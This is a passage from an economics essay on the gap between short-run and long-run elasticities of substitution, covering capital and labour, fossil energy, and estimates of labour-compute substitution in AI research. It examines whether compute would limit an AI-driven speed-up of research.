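León-Ledesma and Satchi study capital and labour, for which most short-run estimates of the elasticity are well below one. Yet the two inputs' shares of income were roughly constant in the United States from 1929 to 2011 and in Britain from 1921 to 2012. The economist Hirofumi Uzawa showed that steady growth with constant shares requires either an elasticity of one or technical progress that augments only labour. León-Ledesma and Satchi doubt that progress augments only labour, because investment goods have become steadily cheaper relative to other goods, which has much the same effect as capital-augmenting progress.

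Their solution is a menu with a constant rate of exchange, where changing technology uses up part of a firm's output and larger changes use up more. Firms are competitive and have constant returns to scale. A firm might, for example, move its customer support from the telephone to the web, which changes what equipment and staff each contribute. The elasticity is σ immediately after a shock and rises to one once firms have fully adjusted. The long-run value is one for any short-run production function in which the inputs are gross complements, provided that a technical condition rules out extreme choices.

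The gradual adjustment also affects how income shares respond to a general rise in productivity. Capital is fixed at first, so its share of income rises with output. As firms accumulate capital, its share falls, possibly below its old level, until the change in technology restores it. León-Ledesma and Satchi put this mechanism into a model of the American economy and report that the model matches the short- and medium-run movements of labour's share well.

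León-Ledesma and Satchi also construct menus for which σ_L is above one while σ is below it. Some economists, including Thomas Piketty, have argued that capital's share is rising in the long run, which would fit such a menu. León-Ledesma and Satchi consider this argument far from settled because the measurements are disputed. Their formula gives the menu that produces any chosen σ_L above σ. For example, a σ of 0.5 and a σ_L of 1.5 require a δ of −1.25.

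### Did the authors choose the menu to fit the result?

If some menu exists for every σ_L, an economist can obtain any long-run elasticity by assuming the right menu. Models that derive menus from ideas do not avoid this problem, because they replace an assumption about the menu with one about the distribution of ideas. Growiec complains that Caselli and Coleman postulated the form of their menu without justification, but admits that he gave none when he first used the Weibull distribution.

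Jones has a reason for assuming a Pareto distribution that does not involve income shares. Samuel Kortum had shown that models in which people search for ideas can produce steady growth only if ideas follow this distribution. When the number of ideas grows at a constant rate, percentage improvements in the best idea so far slow down if very good ideas are rarer than under a Pareto distribution, and speed up if they are more common. Jones can therefore explain both steady growth and stable income shares with a single assumption. That makes his result more than a restatement, but it still relies on the two productivities being independent. We also cannot infer from steady growth in the whole economy how ideas about AI research are distributed.

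León-Ledesma and Satchi argue for a constant rate of exchange on more pragmatic grounds. They want a production function that fits both short-run and long-run data and that other economists can use without modelling innovation. Since they chose the menu partly because it reproduces constant shares, those shares are weak evidence that the menu is correct. We also have no comparable record of constant shares for labour and research compute.

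Growiec defends the Weibull distribution by arguing that a technology has many parts, all of which must work. In his example, the space shuttle Challenger exploded because an inexpensive seal failed. Suppose the quality of an idea equals the quality of its worst part, and that the parts are independent draws from the same distribution. A theorem about extreme values then implies that, as the number of parts grows, the quality of the whole idea approaches a Weibull distribution after rescaling. If the parts follow a Pareto, uniform or truncated normal distribution, α is one. The long-run elasticity is then

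σ_L = 1/(2 − σ),

which lies between 0.5 and one.

This argument determines α without using any evidence about elasticities, so it is the most independent of the three. But its assumptions are strong. Growiec concedes that good parts can often compensate for bad ones, and he excludes several common distributions, such as the lognormal, for which the theorem does not give a Weibull result. He recommends using productivity data to test the Weibull distribution against the Pareto. If his argument applied to AI research, a laboratory with a σ of 0.5 would have a σ_L of only 0.67.

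### Menus that reassign tasks

Menus of factor-augmenting technologies leave out automation, which moves tasks from one input to another. Automation can remove the ceiling on output even if the tasks themselves are perfect complements.

Suppose a research project consists of many tasks, each with a position i between 0 and 1, and needs all of them in equal amounts. One unit of compute can do one unit of any task. Labour can also do any task, but one unit of task i takes 1/(1 − i)² units of labour, which is 4 units for the task at 0.5 and 100 for the task at 0.9. A laboratory therefore uses labour for the tasks nearest 0 and compute for the rest. If compute does a share β of the tasks, Y units of research require βY units of compute and (1/β − 1)Y units of labour, which is the total labour needed for all the other tasks.

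The laboratory has one unit of compute and starts with two units of labour, so it divides the tasks equally and produces two units of research. The next table compares a laboratory that keeps this division with one that can change it.

| Labour | Output, tasks fixed | Output, tasks reassigned | Share of tasks that use compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 2 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 90 | 2 | 10 | 0.10 |
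| 9,900 | 2 | 100 | 0.01 |

Extra labour is useless if the division of tasks is fixed, because σ is then zero, but if the laboratory can reassign tasks, output eventually grows with roughly the square root of labour, without limit. The laboratory still needs every task, and labour can never completely replace compute because the tasks nearest 1 would take an almost unlimited amount of labour. But as labour grows, the laboratory concentrates its compute on fewer and fewer tasks. σ_L falls from 1.5 at the start to 1.13 when labour reaches 20, and approaches one from above as labour grows further.

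In this example, reassigning tasks has the same effect as raising A_K and lowering A_L, since a unit of compute supports 1/β units of research. The effect on the ceiling is larger if the tasks are less strict complements. Halving the share of tasks that use compute doubles the ceiling when the tasks are perfect complements, but quadruples it when the elasticity between tasks is 0.5.

The result changes if labour cannot do some of the tasks. If 5 per cent of tasks require compute, output cannot exceed 20, which is ten times its starting level. The laboratory reaches this limit at 380 units of labour, after which more labour again adds nothing to output. Below 380 units, the two cases are indistinguishable.

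Growiec (2022), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, makes the same distinction for an economy in which machines take over work from people. Each complex task has several steps. If machines can do only some of them, demand for human work on the rest rises, and the scarcity of that work eventually limits growth. If machines can do every step, demand for human work falls and the bottleneck disappears. The move from partial to full automation turns people and machines from complements into substitutes, and the human share of output goes from rising to falling. In the laboratory above, labour takes over tasks from scarce compute, but the ceiling likewise disappears only if no task strictly requires compute.

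A new technology can also remove the need for an input. Suppose a laboratory with σ = 0.5 and γ = 0.5 starts with one unit each of compute and labour and produces one unit of research. It can also use a theoretical method that needs no experiments but yields only 0.01 units of research per unit of labour. The results of the two methods add up. At first, all labour goes into experiments, where its marginal product is higher. If compute stays fixed and labour grows about 13-fold, the marginal product of labour in experiments falls to 0.01, and all further labour goes into theory. With 1,000 times the original labour, the laboratory produces 11.7 units of research, compared with 2.0 from experiments alone, and its output grows without limit as labour increases.

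An economist who studied this laboratory before labour had grown 13-fold would estimate an elasticity of 0.5 in both the short run and the long run. The estimate would be correct for that range of inputs, but the ceiling calculated from it would be wrong.

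## Measured short-run and long-run elasticities in energy, capital and labour

The theory allows a gap of almost any size between σ and σ_L, so it has to be measured from data. The gap is hard to measure because prices and technology change at the same time, and economists observe only their combined effect on the inputs firms use.

### Separating substitution from technical change

Suppose energy doubles in price relative to other inputs between two years, and firms' ratio of energy to other inputs falls by 20 per cent. An economist who assumes that technology stood still would calculate a σ of 0.32. But other values of σ fit the same two observations if technology changed too. Let p be the relative price of energy, and let A_E and A_X measure how far technology augments energy and the other inputs. Rearranging Acemoglu's formula for relative marginal products gives

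E/X = constant × p^(−σ) · (A_E/A_X)^(σ−1).

The table shows how much A_E/A_X must have changed for each σ to fit. All figures are multiples of first-year values.

| σ | E/X if only the price had changed | Change in A_E/A_X needed to reach 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 0.32 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 2.00 | 0.25 | 3.20 |

A third year of data would add another observation, but also another unknown value of A_E/A_X. More generally, Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978) showed in *Measurement of the Elasticity of Factor Substitution and Bias of Technical Change* that time series of output, inputs and prices cannot separate σ from biased technical change unless the economist restricts how technology may change. One can assume, for example, that technology changes smoothly, or compare firms that face different prices at the same time.

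Estimating σ_L requires a further assumption about what caused the technical change. In the first row of the table, σ is zero and firms use less energy only because A_E/A_X rose by 25 per cent. The elasticity over the whole period is 0.32 if expensive energy caused that improvement, but still zero if the improvement would have happened anyway. Hicks faced the same difficulty in separating induced from autonomous inventions.

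### Fossil energy in the United States

The clearest evidence that long-run elasticities exceed short-run ones comes from energy. In *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021) found very low substitution between fossil energy and other inputs in the short run and significant substitution in the long run. The figures below come from their 2019 working paper, which uses American data from 1949 onwards. Its model combines capital and labour in a Cobb-Douglas function, then combines the result with fossil energy in a CES function.

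In these data, energy's share of output closely follows its price. That suggests a σ near zero, because firms that cannot cut their energy use pay more when the price rises. To separate σ from technical change, Hassler and colleagues assume that technology does not jump up and down from year to year. Suppose the price of energy doubles in a year and firms use as much energy per unit of output as before, so that energy's share doubles. The CES function then implies that A_E fell by 1.4 per cent if σ is 0.02, by 50 per cent if σ is 0.5 and by 94 per cent if σ is 0.8, so only a very low σ gives a believable history of technology.

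With σ set at 0.02, energy-saving technology improved by 0.1 per cent a year until 1973 and by 2.54 per cent a year from then until 2009. Progress in the technology that augments capital and labour slowed after 1970, as one would expect if research had shifted towards saving energy. Hassler and colleagues then re-estimated σ in a full model of directed research and obtained 0.054 with one statistical method and 0.005 with another, both for a period of one year.

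A rough calculation shows how the elasticity could grow with time. Suppose energy had stayed at twice its old price after 1973, and that the higher price caused all of the acceleration in energy saving. After ten years, firms would have used 21 per cent less energy per unit of output than on the old trend, which implies an elasticity of about 0.35. After twenty years they would have used 38 per cent less, which implies about 0.7. Climate-economy models that Hassler and colleagues cite use elasticities of 0.4 to 0.5 for periods of five or ten years, which are compatible with these figures.

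Price probably did not cause the whole acceleration in energy saving. Energy's share fell sharply between 1981 and the late 1990s as energy became cheaper, yet energy saving over the whole period after 1973 was far faster than before. The economy also moved from manufacturing towards services, which may need less energy. Hassler and colleagues checked manufacturing separately and found a similar but somewhat weaker acceleration. Their measure also leaves out nuclear and hydroelectric power, so a switch from coal to nuclear would look like energy saving.

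David Popp's *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002) used American patents from 1970 to 1994 to estimate that a one per cent rise in energy prices eventually raises energy patenting by 0.35 per cent. This estimate also supports a causal effect of prices, though it does not measure an elasticity of substitution.

### Does energy reach Cobb-Douglas in the long run?

To project the long run, Hassler and colleagues assume a fixed amount of research, which the economy divides between saving energy and saving capital and labour. They estimate that, on the long-run growth path, giving up 0.1 percentage points of annual growth in capital- and labour-augmenting technology raises annual growth in energy-saving technology by about 1.4 points. Research is balanced when the ratio of the growth gained to the growth given up equals the ratio of the other inputs' cost share to energy's. This implies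 a long-run energy share of 6.8 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent in 1949. Without directed research, energy's share would eventually approach 100 per cent as fossil fuel ran down.

In this model, energy's long-run share does not depend on how much fossil fuel there is. If half the stock vanished, energy would become more expensive and its share would rise, but research would then shift towards saving energy until the share returned to 6.8 per cent. For a one-off change of this kind, σ_L is therefore one.

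That value comes from the form of the model more than from the data. Like Kennedy, Hassler and colleagues describe the menu as a frontier of growth rates, and such a frontier gives a σ_L of one whenever σ is below one. Nordhaus's objection applies here too. If each further saving is harder to find, research will stop before energy's share has fully recovered. The estimated trade-off also rests on little variation, since research made only one clear change of direction, around the oil crisis. When Hassler and colleagues estimated the trade-off from slower movements in the two technologies, the long-run share came out at about 14 per cent.

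Even in the model, the response is weaker than Cobb-Douglas if energy keeps getting scarcer. On the long-run path, energy use falls by 1.5 per cent a year while consumption grows by 1.9 per cent. If energy use had to fall faster, more research would have to go into saving energy, where returns diminish, and energy's share would settle at a higher level. The share would stay the same, and the long-run production function would be exactly Cobb-Douglas, only if the trade-off between the two growth rates were log-linear. *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (2021), by the same economists, applies directed research to a global model and also produces fairly stable long-run cost shares.

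Casey (2024), in *Energy Efficiency and Directed Technical Change*, compares a model of this kind with Cobb-Douglas. In a 2017 version of the paper, Casey calls it a putty-clay model, meaning that designers can choose how much energy a new machine will need, but its owner cannot change this afterwards. Casey built the model to match both the short-run and the long-run elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs, and finds that Cobb-Douglas overstates how much a given path of energy taxes would reduce cumulative energy use.

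This could happen even if σ_L were exactly one. Suppose a tax permanently doubles the relative price of energy, and the elasticity starts at zero and closes 5 per cent of its remaining distance to one each year. Over thirty years, firms use 28 per cent less energy in total relative to other inputs, whereas a Cobb-Douglas function predicts 50 per cent less from the first day. Comparing cumulative use therefore shows that Cobb-Douglas is wrong about the transition, but not whether relative energy use eventually falls by the predicted 50 per cent.

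### Capital and labour in American manufacturing

*Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) uses data on individual plants to estimate the aggregate elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in American manufacturing. The elasticity is 0.5 to 0.7 and has declined slightly since the 1970s. Writers on AI research also use this estimate.

A 2014 version of the paper shows that the aggregate elasticity is a weighted average of the elasticity within plants and the elasticity of demand for plants' products. A profit-maximising plant with some power over its price always sells where the elasticity of demand is above one. Since the aggregate elasticity is 0.5 to 0.7, the elasticity within plants must be lower.

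The difference arises because customers move between plants. Suppose two plants have equal sales and cannot change their production methods. Labour makes up 60 per cent of cost in the first and 40 per cent in the second. If wages rise by 10 per cent, costs rise by 6 per cent in the first plant and 4 per cent in the second. Both raise their prices in line with costs, and if the elasticity of demand is 3, the first loses 16 per cent of its sales and the second 11 per cent. The two plants together now use 1.1 per cent more capital per worker, which implies an aggregate elasticity of substitution of 0.12 even though neither plant has substituted capital for labour. If each plant also had an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the aggregate would be 0.60.

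This gap depends on how much plants differ in their use of capital, and would disappear if they were all alike. Unlike the gap between σ and σ_L, it does not require new technology. In their 2014 working paper, Oberfield and Raval also reported a substantially higher aggregate elasticity in less-developed countries.

Oberfield and Raval avoid the identification problem by comparing plants at one point in time, which lets them measure responses to prices without assuming anything about how technology evolves. For the same reason, their estimate leaves out any technology that a change in wages would lead people to invent. It may still include part of the long-run response, since the plants may have had years to choose among existing machines.

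We therefore have no direct measurement of σ_L for capital and labour to compare with 0.5 to 0.7. The main evidence that σ_L is higher is the long stability of income shares, which León-Ledesma and Satchi set out to explain. If they are right that the long-run elasticity is one, the gap for manufacturing would be 0.3 to 0.5.

### Elasticities inferred from innovation

In *Distorted Innovation* (2023), Acemoglu works in the opposite direction, from the response of invention to the elasticity. The study re-estimates three earlier data sets:

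- automation patents in 66 countries between 1986 and 2015, where an ageing workforce raises demand for automation;
- medical articles on 279 diseases in 193 countries between 1990 and 2019, where a heavier burden of disease raises demand for treatments;
- patents for clean and dirty car technology at 3,412 firms between 1986 and 2005, where fuel prices change the demand for each.

Each regression estimates the long-run response of research to demand and how much past inventions in a field make new ones there easier. The second effect corresponds to a negative menu curvature, δ. For automation, the response is 1.14 and δ is −0.23. In Acemoglu's theory, the response to market size equals (σ − 1)/(1 + σδ), so σ must be 1.69. For cars, the calculation also allows for fuel's share of cost.

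The study does not report long-run elasticities, but they can be calculated from its estimates with the formula σ_L = (1 + σδ)/(2 + δ − σ). Acemoglu ran each regression on both five-year and ten-year periods.

| Field | Period | σ | δ | Implied σ_L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | 5 years | 1.69 | −0.23 | 7.6 |
| Automation | 10 years | 1.85 | −0.24 | slopes upward |
| Medicine | 5 years | 1.10 | −0.07 | 1.11 |
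| Medicine | 10 years | 1.14 | 0 | 1.16 |
| Cars | 5 years | 2.73 | −0.19 | slopes upward |
| Cars | 10 years | 2.53 | −0.14 | slopes upward |

In medicine the gap is almost zero. In the other two fields, either the gap is very large or relative demand slopes upward, which is strong relative bias. The figure of 7.6 is very sensitive to σ, and would become infinite if σ were 1.77 instead of 1.69.

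These regressions do not measure how much of each input firms use when relative prices change. Acemoglu infers σ from patents and articles. In his theory, a larger market attracts research only if σ is above one, so any study that finds this effect will also find that the inputs are gross substitutes. Acemoglu calls the results suggestive and advises ample caution.

A historical case that Acemoglu reviews gives more direct evidence of strong bias because it includes prices. In *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (2015), W. Walker Hanlon studied the American Civil War, when a naval blockade cut British mills off from American cotton. The mills turned to Indian cotton, which their spinning machines could not handle well. Inventors responded with a burst of patents for spinning but not for weaving. Acemoglu concludes from cotton prices that the response was large enough to produce the equivalent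 of strong bias.

### The size of the gap and the threshold of one

Among pairs of inputs that start as complements, energy and other inputs have the largest measured gap between short-run and long-run elasticities. Their elasticity is at most about 0.05 within a year and may reach a third after a decade. If the model's frontier is right, it approaches one, but only over several decades. A long-run elasticity near one would exceed what Acemoglu's single-period example allows, since σ_L there is at most 0.5 when σ is zero, unless δ is negative.

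The speed of adjustment in one industry may be a poor guide to the speed in others. Power stations, vehicles and buildings last for decades, and in Casey's model the energy needs of existing machines cannot change. The spinners in Hanlon's study responded much sooner because they faced a sudden shortage and could adapt their machines.

None of these studies observed inputs changing from gross complements to gross substitutes. The inputs with a σ_L above one in Acemoglu's study already had a σ above one, and capital and labour reach a σ_L of one only if León-Ledesma and Satchi's menu is correct. The energy studies could hardly have found such a change, because the frontier in Hassler and colleagues' model does not allow σ_L to exceed one.

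If the elasticity of substitution is below one in the short run and above one in the long run, a lasting rise in an input's price will first raise its cost share and later reduce it below its original level, even if the price stays high and nothing else changes. The cost share of energy in the United States rose after 1973. It fell after 1981, but the price of energy was also falling.

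## Estimates of labour-compute substitution in AI research, 2025 and 2026

When researchers at Epoch argued that compute would limit AI progress, they knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they used one from manufacturing. Later in 2025, Whitfill and Wu produced the first estimates from AI laboratories. They found that labour and compute are strong substitutes or strong complements, depending on how one counts compute.

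### A ceiling borrowed from manufacturing

Epoch argues, in a passage quoted by Forethought, that if experiments and insight are complements, an acceleration driven by software alone can last only until compute runs short. Complementarity is common elsewhere in the economy, so Epoch's researchers expected some in AI research too. As an example, they cited Oberfield and Raval's elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between capital and labour, which they judged low enough to end the acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold.

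Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's reply, was unsure where the tenfold figure came from and reconstructed the argument from the ceiling formula. With γ at 0.5, Epoch's elasticity implies a maximum speed-up of about six times. Davidson had heard that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the maximum between 2 and 100 times. At ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) it is about 30 times, so inputs can be gross complements and still allow a large speed-up.

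Davidson gives seven reasons to expect a higher ρ in AI research, ordered roughly from least to most important. The difference between short-run and long-run elasticities is second on the list, so he does not rely on it heavily. He concludes from it only that values of ρ very close to zero deserve as much attention as the published estimates. His last reason draws on the same idea. AI research can progress by several routes, such as extrapolating from small experiments or designing better ones. Each route may have its own ρ, and laboratories will use the one that best suits abundant labour. As with any technology menu, this removes the ceiling only if the need for compute can fall without limit.

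Davidson also infers ρ from how fast he thinks progress could become. He finds a maximum speed-up below 10-fold implausible and one below 30-fold somewhat implausible, so he places ρ between −0.2 and 0. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour, such as running smaller experiments or stopping failing ones early. These are changes of method, so his range describes the long run, and the elasticity could still be much lower while methods stay fixed.

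The inference also depends on γ. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Whitfill cites a press report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Compute's share is then 59 per cent, and setting γ to 0.59 lowers the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 from 32 to 14.

Davidson adds that published elasticities measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if all researchers were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. The median answer was six times, which would reach the maximum speed-up implied by Epoch's elasticity. But better researchers raise that maximum only if they also learn more from each experiment, which augments compute.

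Davidson expects compute bottlenecks to matter little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That seems optimistic for the lower end of his range for ρ. At ρ = −0.2, a thousand times the labour yields only about a third as much research effort as at ρ = 0, and 100,000 times the labour yields about a sixteenth as much. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware.

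### Can a low elasticity fit the past?

In the forum discussion of Forethought's essay, one commenter argued that a low σ is hard to reconcile with history. Compute for experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years since AlexNet, an image-recognition model that helped start the deep-learning boom, while human labour in frontier research had grown by only three or four. If the two inputs were strong complements over that range, one of them should have become almost useless.

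Suppose a one per cent increase in either compute or labour now adds equally to research effort, and that compute per researcher has grown 100,000-fold since AlexNet. If ρ = −0.4 and technology is unchanged, one per cent more compute at the time of AlexNet would have added 100 times as much to research effort as one per cent more researchers. The extra researchers would have added only 0.01 per cent. If ρ = −0.2, they would have added 0.09 per cent, which is still low but less absurd.

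Another commenter replied that σ cannot be inferred from quantities alone, because compute had also become much cheaper relative to wages. This is correct, but a low σ would require an enormous change in prices. If laboratories minimise costs and technology stays the same, a 100,000-fold rise in compute per researcher requires the relative price of compute to fall 14-million-fold at σ = 0.7, compared with 87-fold at σ = 2.58.

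A low σ is still possible if technology changed. For example, better software tools may have increased each researcher's effective labour enough to keep pace with compute. But if technology changed that much in 13 years, a ceiling calculated with today's technology is a poor guide to the long run.

Davidson accepted the objection as it applies to raw compute and became more confident that ρ is above −0.2. He thought the objection was weaker when the second input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which each use about one per cent as much compute as the largest training run. Laboratories have enlarged their training runs at least as fast as their total compute, so this number has probably not grown. He guessed that effective labour had grown about tenfold in a decade, after allowing for duplicated work and lower average quality. At ρ = −0.4, a tenfold rise in labour raises compute's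 share of the combined contribution from 50 to 72 per cent, so extra labour is still useful.

The first commenter also described a model with a low ceiling that is consistent with the past growth of compute. Labour multiplies what a given amount of compute can achieve, but only up to a fixed limit. More compute always helps, but if the limit is ten times the present level, extra labour alone can never speed up research more than tenfold. The commenter found the model somewhat plausible, although it implies that labour eventually becomes worthless if both inputs keep growing. The historical objection is therefore strong evidence against a CES function with a low, constant σ and fixed technology, but it does not rule out a low ceiling.

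Experiments may also limit progress because researchers have to run some of them one after another, and more chips would not change that. Davidson expects this limit to apply to some extent. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a July 2026 report on how limits to parallel work could delay very rapid progress even after AI systems take over research.

### Four laboratories, 2014 to 2024

Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, with one observation for each firm in each year and 27 in all. If a laboratory minimises costs, its ratio of research compute K to human labour H follows

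ln(K/H) = σ·ln(w/r) + constant,

where w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. The regression estimates σ from how this ratio moves with relative prices, and gives each firm its own constant.

Much of the data is approximate. The headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu took some wages from company accounts and estimated others from job advertisements and salary websites. They used cloud rental rates for the price of compute and Epoch's estimates for training compute. They had no data series for research compute, so they assumed it was a constant one third of training compute. They also assumed that AI systems contributed no research labour before 2025.

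A second version of the model replaces raw compute with the number of frontier-scale experiments a laboratory can run,

E = x·K/K_train,

where K_train is training compute and x is the extrapolation factor. If a laboratory can learn what it needs from experiments a thousandth the size of a frontier run, x is 1,000. The value of x does not affect the estimate of σ as long as x stays constant. In practice, this version adds training compute to the regression as a control.

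The table gives the main estimates and the checks in the appendix, with standard errors in brackets.

| Sample or method | Observations | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
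| Adjusted compute prices | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The model does not allow a negative σ, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour cannot replace frontier experiments at all. Whitfill and Wu also calculated standard errors that allow for noise in the data, which are larger, at 0.66 for the raw-compute estimate and 0.42 for the frontier-experiments estimate. The 95 per cent range is then 1.3 to 3.9 for raw compute. For frontier experiments it extends up to 0.72, which is high enough to include the manufacturing estimate of 0.7.

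If researchers become more productive, their wages may rise and each may use more compute, even if neither change causes the other. To account for this, Whitfill and Wu used the general level of skilled wages near each laboratory to predict the wages it paid. The results, shown in the last row of the table, changed little, though for frontier experiments the predictor was slightly weaker than economists usually require.

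Whitfill and Wu describe all their checks as qualitatively similar, which is true of the frontier column, but two of the raw-compute results do not clearly support gross substitutes. The estimate from 2020 onwards is less than one standard error above one, and the estimate with adjusted compute prices is below one. Whitfill and Wu urge caution because the data are unreliable, cover few firms and years, and do not show which version of the model is correct.

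### Why the two estimates disagree

Both results reflect a rise in laboratories' spending on compute relative to wages. Raw compute became cheaper relative to wages, so its share of spending could rise only if laboratories bought much more of it, which implies that σ is above one. But frontier training runs grew so quickly that an experiment of frontier size became more expensive. If compute is priced by the frontier experiment, the rising share implies that laboratories did not cut back much, so σ is below one.

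The next table illustrates this with invented figures. A laboratory's headcount grows fivefold, its research and training compute each grow a thousandfold, and the price of compute relative to wages falls to an eighth of its old level.

| Change over the period | Raw compute | Frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity per researcher | × 200 | ÷ 5 |
| Price relative to a wage | ÷ 8 | × 125 |
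| Spending relative to wages | × 25 | × 25 |
| Implied σ | 2.5 | 0.33 |

Spending on compute is the same whichever unit is used, so if compute's share rises and the two prices move in opposite directions, one elasticity must be above 1 and the other below 1. A different ratio of research to training compute would not change this. If research compute had grown only 200-fold in the example, the elasticities would be 1.8 and 0.67.

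Assuming a constant ratio also makes the number of frontier experiments constant by construction, and Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. If σ were zero, a laboratory would need experiments and researchers in fixed proportions, so with a constant number of experiments it would have had no reason to hire anyone. Yet Cunningham and colleagues report that, in Whitfill and Wu's own data, headcount at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year from 2022 to 2024. Either labour replaced some experiments, or something outside the model explains the hiring.

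Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions. The raw-compute version has better data, but if it were correct, controlling for training compute should not have changed σ, and it changed σ a lot. This test is weaker than it seems because they calculated research compute from training compute, so any error in the training figures appears in both the ratio they want to explain and the control.

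The choice depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a May 2025 guest article in Epoch AI's newsletter, reports that the largest past advances in algorithms needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A critic replied under the same title on the forum LessWrong that the three largest advances the article identified had all begun at tiny scale. The critic conceded that the versions in modern systems probably came from larger experiments, but thought that careful small-scale work might have found those versions too.

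Davidson adds that if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past decade as such experiments became scarcer. This argument counts against a σ near zero, but it is weaker against moderate complementarity, because growth in the number of researchers could have made up for fewer experiments.

### Which run do these estimates measure?

The regressions use up to eleven years of data and do not hold methods fixed. During that time, laboratories turned to large language models, which benefit greatly from more compute. This shift raises compute per researcher at any given price, so the estimate of 2.58 may combine substitution with compute-using technical change.

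The invented example shows how much of this change a low elasticity would require. Compute per researcher rose 200-fold while the relative price of compute fell to an eighth of its earlier level. If σ is 0.7, the fall in price explains only a 4.3-fold rise. To explain the rest, new technology would have to raise the marginal product of compute relative to labour about 240-fold at given quantities, compared with 25-fold if σ is one.

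The figure of 2.58 is an estimate of σ_L if cheap compute led laboratories to develop these methods, but it measures neither σ nor σ_L if they would have developed them anyway. As with energy, we cannot tell which from the regression alone. The estimate for the period from 2020 is lower, as we would expect if elasticities are smaller over shorter periods, but it is too imprecise to confirm this.

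The frontier estimate is no clearer. Controlling for training compute removes much of the common trend, so what remains may reflect shorter-run responses. The model also holds x constant, so it cannot show whether laboratories would learn to use smaller experiments if labour became abundant, which is one of the main ways they could adapt.

In his forum comments, Whitfill acknowledges that laboratories' costs may not fit the model either, because hiring very quickly may be expensive and large buyers may get discounts on chips. If these effects changed over time, they would bias the estimate of σ. He suggests adding earlier headcount to the regression to correct for part of the problem.

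Whitfill also agrees that σ may change over time. If it began above one and later fell below, AI progress could accelerate sharply and then stall. Data from the early phase would not reveal the limit, as with the laboratory whose labour can take over all but 5 per cent of research tasks.

### When better algorithms make experiments cheaper

In Whitfill and Wu's model, the condition for explosive growth when σ is below one is that φ exceeds one. This condition depends on the assumption that better algorithms increase the number of AI workers but not the number of experiments. Davidson objects that better algorithms increase both, because a laboratory whose algorithms become twice as efficient can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability.

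Suppose AI systems do all the research, and let K and L be the research compute and AI labour available at the initial quality of algorithms. Better algorithms multiply both by A. With constant returns to scale, F(AK, AL) equals A·F(K, L), so algorithms improve at the rate

θ·A^(φ+λ)·F(K, L)^λ.

Growth is then explosive if φ + λ exceeds one, whatever the value of σ. The effective quantity of compute for experiments is no longer fixed, because progress keeps increasing it.

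In his comments, Whitfill accepts this point and says it changed his view. He also considers a case where one kind of research makes experiments cheaper and another makes AI labour cheaper. Substitution then matters only if one of the two would grow explosively and the other would not. If both have high enough returns, growth is explosive even when the inputs are complements.

The argument does not apply to frontier experiments if the frontier keeps moving. Better algorithms increase the effective compute of experiments and of the largest training run in the same proportion, so A cancels from their ratio. Whitfill suggests that a laboratory might avoid this by not training larger models for a while.

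Better algorithms also affect estimates of σ based on raw compute. If algorithms make each chip A times as useful for experiments, the true input is A·K and its true price is r/A. Suppose the price of compute relative to wages halves and compute per researcher rises sixfold, which implies a σ of about 2.6. If algorithms also become four times as efficient, the effective price falls to an eighth and the effective quantity rises 24-fold, so σ is 1.5. Because this correction multiplies the rise in quantity and the fall in price by the same factor, it can bring an estimate closer to one but cannot take it from above one to below.

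Whitfill describes the omission as a missing A in relative prices. Correcting only the price in this example, and not the quantity, gives an apparent σ of 0.86. That is close to the 0.89 in Whitfill and Wu's appendix, where they say only that they changed how they calculated compute prices. If they corrected the price alone, 0.89 is too low and is not good evidence that the inputs are complements.

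Some modellers replace the CES function with a product of powers, of the kind that Jones used to describe research. With both inputs benefiting from better algorithms, the rate of improvement becomes

θ·A^φ·(A^a·K)^β·(A^b·L)^λ,

where a and b measure how much better algorithms add to effective compute and effective labour, and β and λ measure how much each input contributes. If chips are fixed, growth accelerates when φ + aβ + bλ exceeds one. A CES function describes only how inputs combine at one time, whereas this equation also includes the feedback from past discoveries.

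But σ is always one in a product of powers, so the model assumes from the start that research effort has no ceiling, and it cannot be used to test whether compute is a bottleneck. One can keep the feedback and replace the product with a CES function. If σ is below one and better algorithms add more to labour than to compute, experiments eventually determine the pace of research. The condition for acceleration then becomes φ + aλ > 1, where λ is now the exponent on the whole CES function, and b no longer matters. A laboratory in this position needs algorithms that let it run experiments with less compute, and more capable AI workers help only to the extent that they find such algorithms.

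### What a laboratory could measure

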